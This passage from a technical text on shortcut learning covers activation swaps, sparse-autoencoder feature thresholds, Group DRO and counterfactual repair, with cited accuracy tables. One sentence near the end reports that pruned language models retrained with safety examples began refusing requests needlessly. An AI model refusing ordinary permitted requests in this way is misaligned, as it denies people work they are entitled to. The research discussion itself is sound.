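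Swapping activations between the two pictures of a matched pair can reveal a cue that the network used and then dropped, even though a probe on the last layer would miss it. If a swap doesn't change the output, the engineer still has to try other layers and positions.

All of these tests require a suspected cue. Researchers can look for failures without one by training an opponent to find them, which is how they discovered the ring attack in Go. Each successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful search proves little, since new attackers later beat the defended Go programs. The opponent also doesn't identify the missing cue, so people have to infer it from the failures.

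Another way to search is with counterfactual explanations, where an image generator is used to find a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's answer. A person then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If darkening the background is enough to reverse the classifier's answer, it relies on a shortcut. The method finds features the network uses, so it reveals an ignored cue only indirectly.

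### The frequency threshold in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to list the features a network represents without anyone naming them first. *Position* (2025) recommends them for discovering unknown concepts. They rely on the idea that a large body of text contains a huge number of concepts but any one passage contains only a few. The autoencoder approximates the network's activations x as

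x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 from a learned dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that dictionary feature is active. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the features at zero.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million features, but only about 12 million were "alive", meaning they activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. They then checked whether the dictionaries had features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the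 number of alive features. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The utility ranking suggests why. The autoencoder also minimises an average loss, and a direction that helps once in a billion tokens barely reduces that average. An autoencoder used to find neglected cues is therefore likely to miss the rarest ones.

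A model can represent a concept that the dictionary lacks. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. A combination of features can also identify a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together indicate New York City.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, calculated how many concepts such combinations can represent. A dictionary of 1,000 features can represent at most 1,000 concepts with one feature each, but up to 500,500 if a concept may use one feature or two. They also proved that, in the standard type of autoencoder, no set of features that must all be active can isolate a concept if some inputs without it lie among those that have it, so that any convex region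 around the concept includes them. Even when a suitable combination exists, someone looking for an unknown cue would still have to find that combination among all the others.

Finding a feature in the dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, Templeton and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and reran the model. They gave it a sentence in which John wants to be alone and asked how John feels. Of the two features that most affected the model's preference for "sad" over "happy", one represented sadness and the other a wish to be alone.

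### Looking for rarer features

Training the dictionary on text where the rare concepts are common can lower the threshold. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens of physics text, retrieved about 14 million similar tokens from a large collection, and fine-tuned an existing autoencoder on them. The resulting dictionary represented many more of the rare physics terms than one fine-tuned on the whole collection.

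They also tested a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

(1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 11. The ordinary average is 1.01, and the high-loss example receives a thousandth of the weight in training. With t = 1, the new loss is 4.1 and that example receives 96 per cent of the weight. The new loss helped cover rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual concepts. It would also give extra weight to a meaningless outlier.

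Muhamed and colleagues also used specialised dictionaries to repair a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by gender. Removing gender features found with these dictionaries improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 12.5 per cent. But they used balanced data to choose which features to remove, so they had to know in advance that gender was the shortcut.

Rare features are also slow to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. If the most common of 16,384 features is active 16,384 times as often as the rarest, the rarest takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn under plain gradient descent. The paper's method, BeFOND, rescales the updates so that all features learn equally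 fast under idealised conditions. It also replaces the usual single-pass encoder with an iterative one, in which overlapping features compete to explain the same activations.

On artificial data with known features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of features better than every method Vafaii and colleagues compared it with. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, a BeFOND dictionary of 524,000 features identified concepts from a single feature with 78.9 per cent accuracy after training on 50 million tokens. An existing dictionary of the same size, trained on 8 billion tokens, reached 77.4 per cent. BeFOND needs more computation per input, however, and the language-model tests didn't measure rare concepts separately. Faster learning also can't recover a concept that is missing from the training data, and one that occurs once in a billion tokens has only a 5 per cent chance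 of appearing in a sample of 50 million.

Larger dictionaries can create new problems. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. They then checked whether the dictionary features that matched "striped" in ordinary pictures switched on when the stripes appeared. As dictionaries grew, their features matched the human labels better but often responded less reliably to the edits. A feature can match a label by responding to something that usually occurs with the attribute, such as a particular background.

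Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, searched image generators for attributes that the models represent but rarely show, such as female doctors. They ranked each dictionary feature by

d × (1 − ν)

where ν is how often the feature is active and d is how much its images differ from the average image, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Including d helps to filter out features that are rare but meaningless. The search needs no list of attributes, but it can't find anything the generator doesn't represent.

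### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The test results suggest where to begin a repair:

| Output responds to the cue? | Probes | Diagnosis | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Simple probe succeeds at the last layer | Unused | Retrain the last layer on balanced examples |
| No | Only a powerful probe succeeds | Never computed | Add or reweight examples and retrain the whole network |
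| No | All fail from some layer onwards | Erased | Retrain from that layer or earlier, or use a sharper input |
| Yes | Succeed early, fail late | Used then dropped | No repair to the output; monitor an earlier layer |

Retraining the last layer is cheap, and it worked well for the classifiers that had relied on the background behind a bird. For a cue the network has not learned, the best-known form of reweighting is Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. Standard training minimises the average loss, while Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

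minimise over weights θ: the largest average loss of any group g

In practice, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high losses as training proceeds.

With ordinary settings this often achieved little. Large networks fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in every group and there is nothing left to reweight. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men, both methods got 41.1 per cent of the worst group right. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent the networks from memorising the rare examples, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large weights. They then compared Group DRO with standard training and with sampling every group equally often. The third data set, MultiNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction:

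| Data set | Average accuracy, standard | Average accuracy, Group DRO | Worst group, standard | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. But the smallest groups in these tests had 56, 1,387 and 1,521 training examples. A million road pictures would contain only about ten closed-bridge signs. If the pictures with signs received half of the total weight, each would carry 5 per cent of the total, and the network could easily memorise all ten.

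### Repair with eight examples

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several remedies with very little data, including last-layer retraining, Group DRO and counterfactual knowledge distillation. Most of their training sets had 800 pictures, and only eight in each rare group contradicted the shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates pictures that reverse the classifier's answer and has a teacher label them. It adds the pictures whose correct answer has not changed to the training data, then retrains the classifier's last layer.

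The figures below are accuracies averaged over the groups:

| Task | Uncorrected | Last layer, balanced examples | Group DRO | Counterfactual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, two rare groups | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, two rare groups | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue, two rare groups | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue, one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
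| Maturity of ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

On the squares, the counterfactual method changed only the last layer and reached 94.5 per cent, so the square's brightness must have been readable there. Retraining the last layer on 32 balanced examples barely helped, because the examples were too few and the network had already fitted them during its original training. Last-layer retraining did much better on the follicles, where it had 372 examples. A poor result from last-layer retraining therefore does not show that the network has erased a cue.

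The comparison gives the counterfactual method some advantage, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. The method also required more resources than any other Delzer and Bender tested. In the tissue task with one rare group, it left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining also need each example's group to be labelled. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups by clustering maps showing which parts of each picture influenced the classifier. This worked well for the squares. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the clusters often followed background colour instead and were unusable. In one of the tissue data sets, a black bar on some images interfered with detecting the difference in colour between hospitals.

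Some newer methods avoid group labels during training. One approach is to train a first network and give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. But *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) points out that two such methods, JTT and AFR, still need group labels to select the final model, and it proposes a method that does not. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group information to choose the final model for every method it compared.

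That choice is unreliable when the rare group is tiny. Delzer and Bender usually had only two validation pictures from each rare group, so the measured accuracy on that group could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. On the squares, Group DRO did slightly better with imperfect group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to this kind of unreliability.

### When the labels never reward the cue

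Reweighting can't help if the labels are wrong or don't depend on the cue. If every picture of a closed bridge is labeled "proceed", giving those pictures more weight reinforces the wrong answer. The engineer has to correct the labels or add a separate output that reports whether the sign is present. At the sign's natural frequency, learning that output could reduce the average loss by at most 0.00018 bits, so it also needs a training set in which the sign is common.

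Changing the training target can greatly change what a network keeps, as Badger found when comparing an autoencoder with a next-token model. But a network may contain a readable cue without using it, so adding a separate sign detector doesn't guarantee that the main output will change to "stop". Rewarding the desired response directly can have side effects. When pruned language models were retrained with safety examples, they began refusing requests needlessly again.

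Group DRO and last-layer retraining need training examples that separate the cue from the shortcut, and sometimes there are none. Delzer and Bender report that the counterfactual method has succeeded even then, because it creates the missing combinations and the teacher labels them. But the teacher must know the right answer, since someone who didn't know what the yellow sign meant would label the new pictures "proceed".
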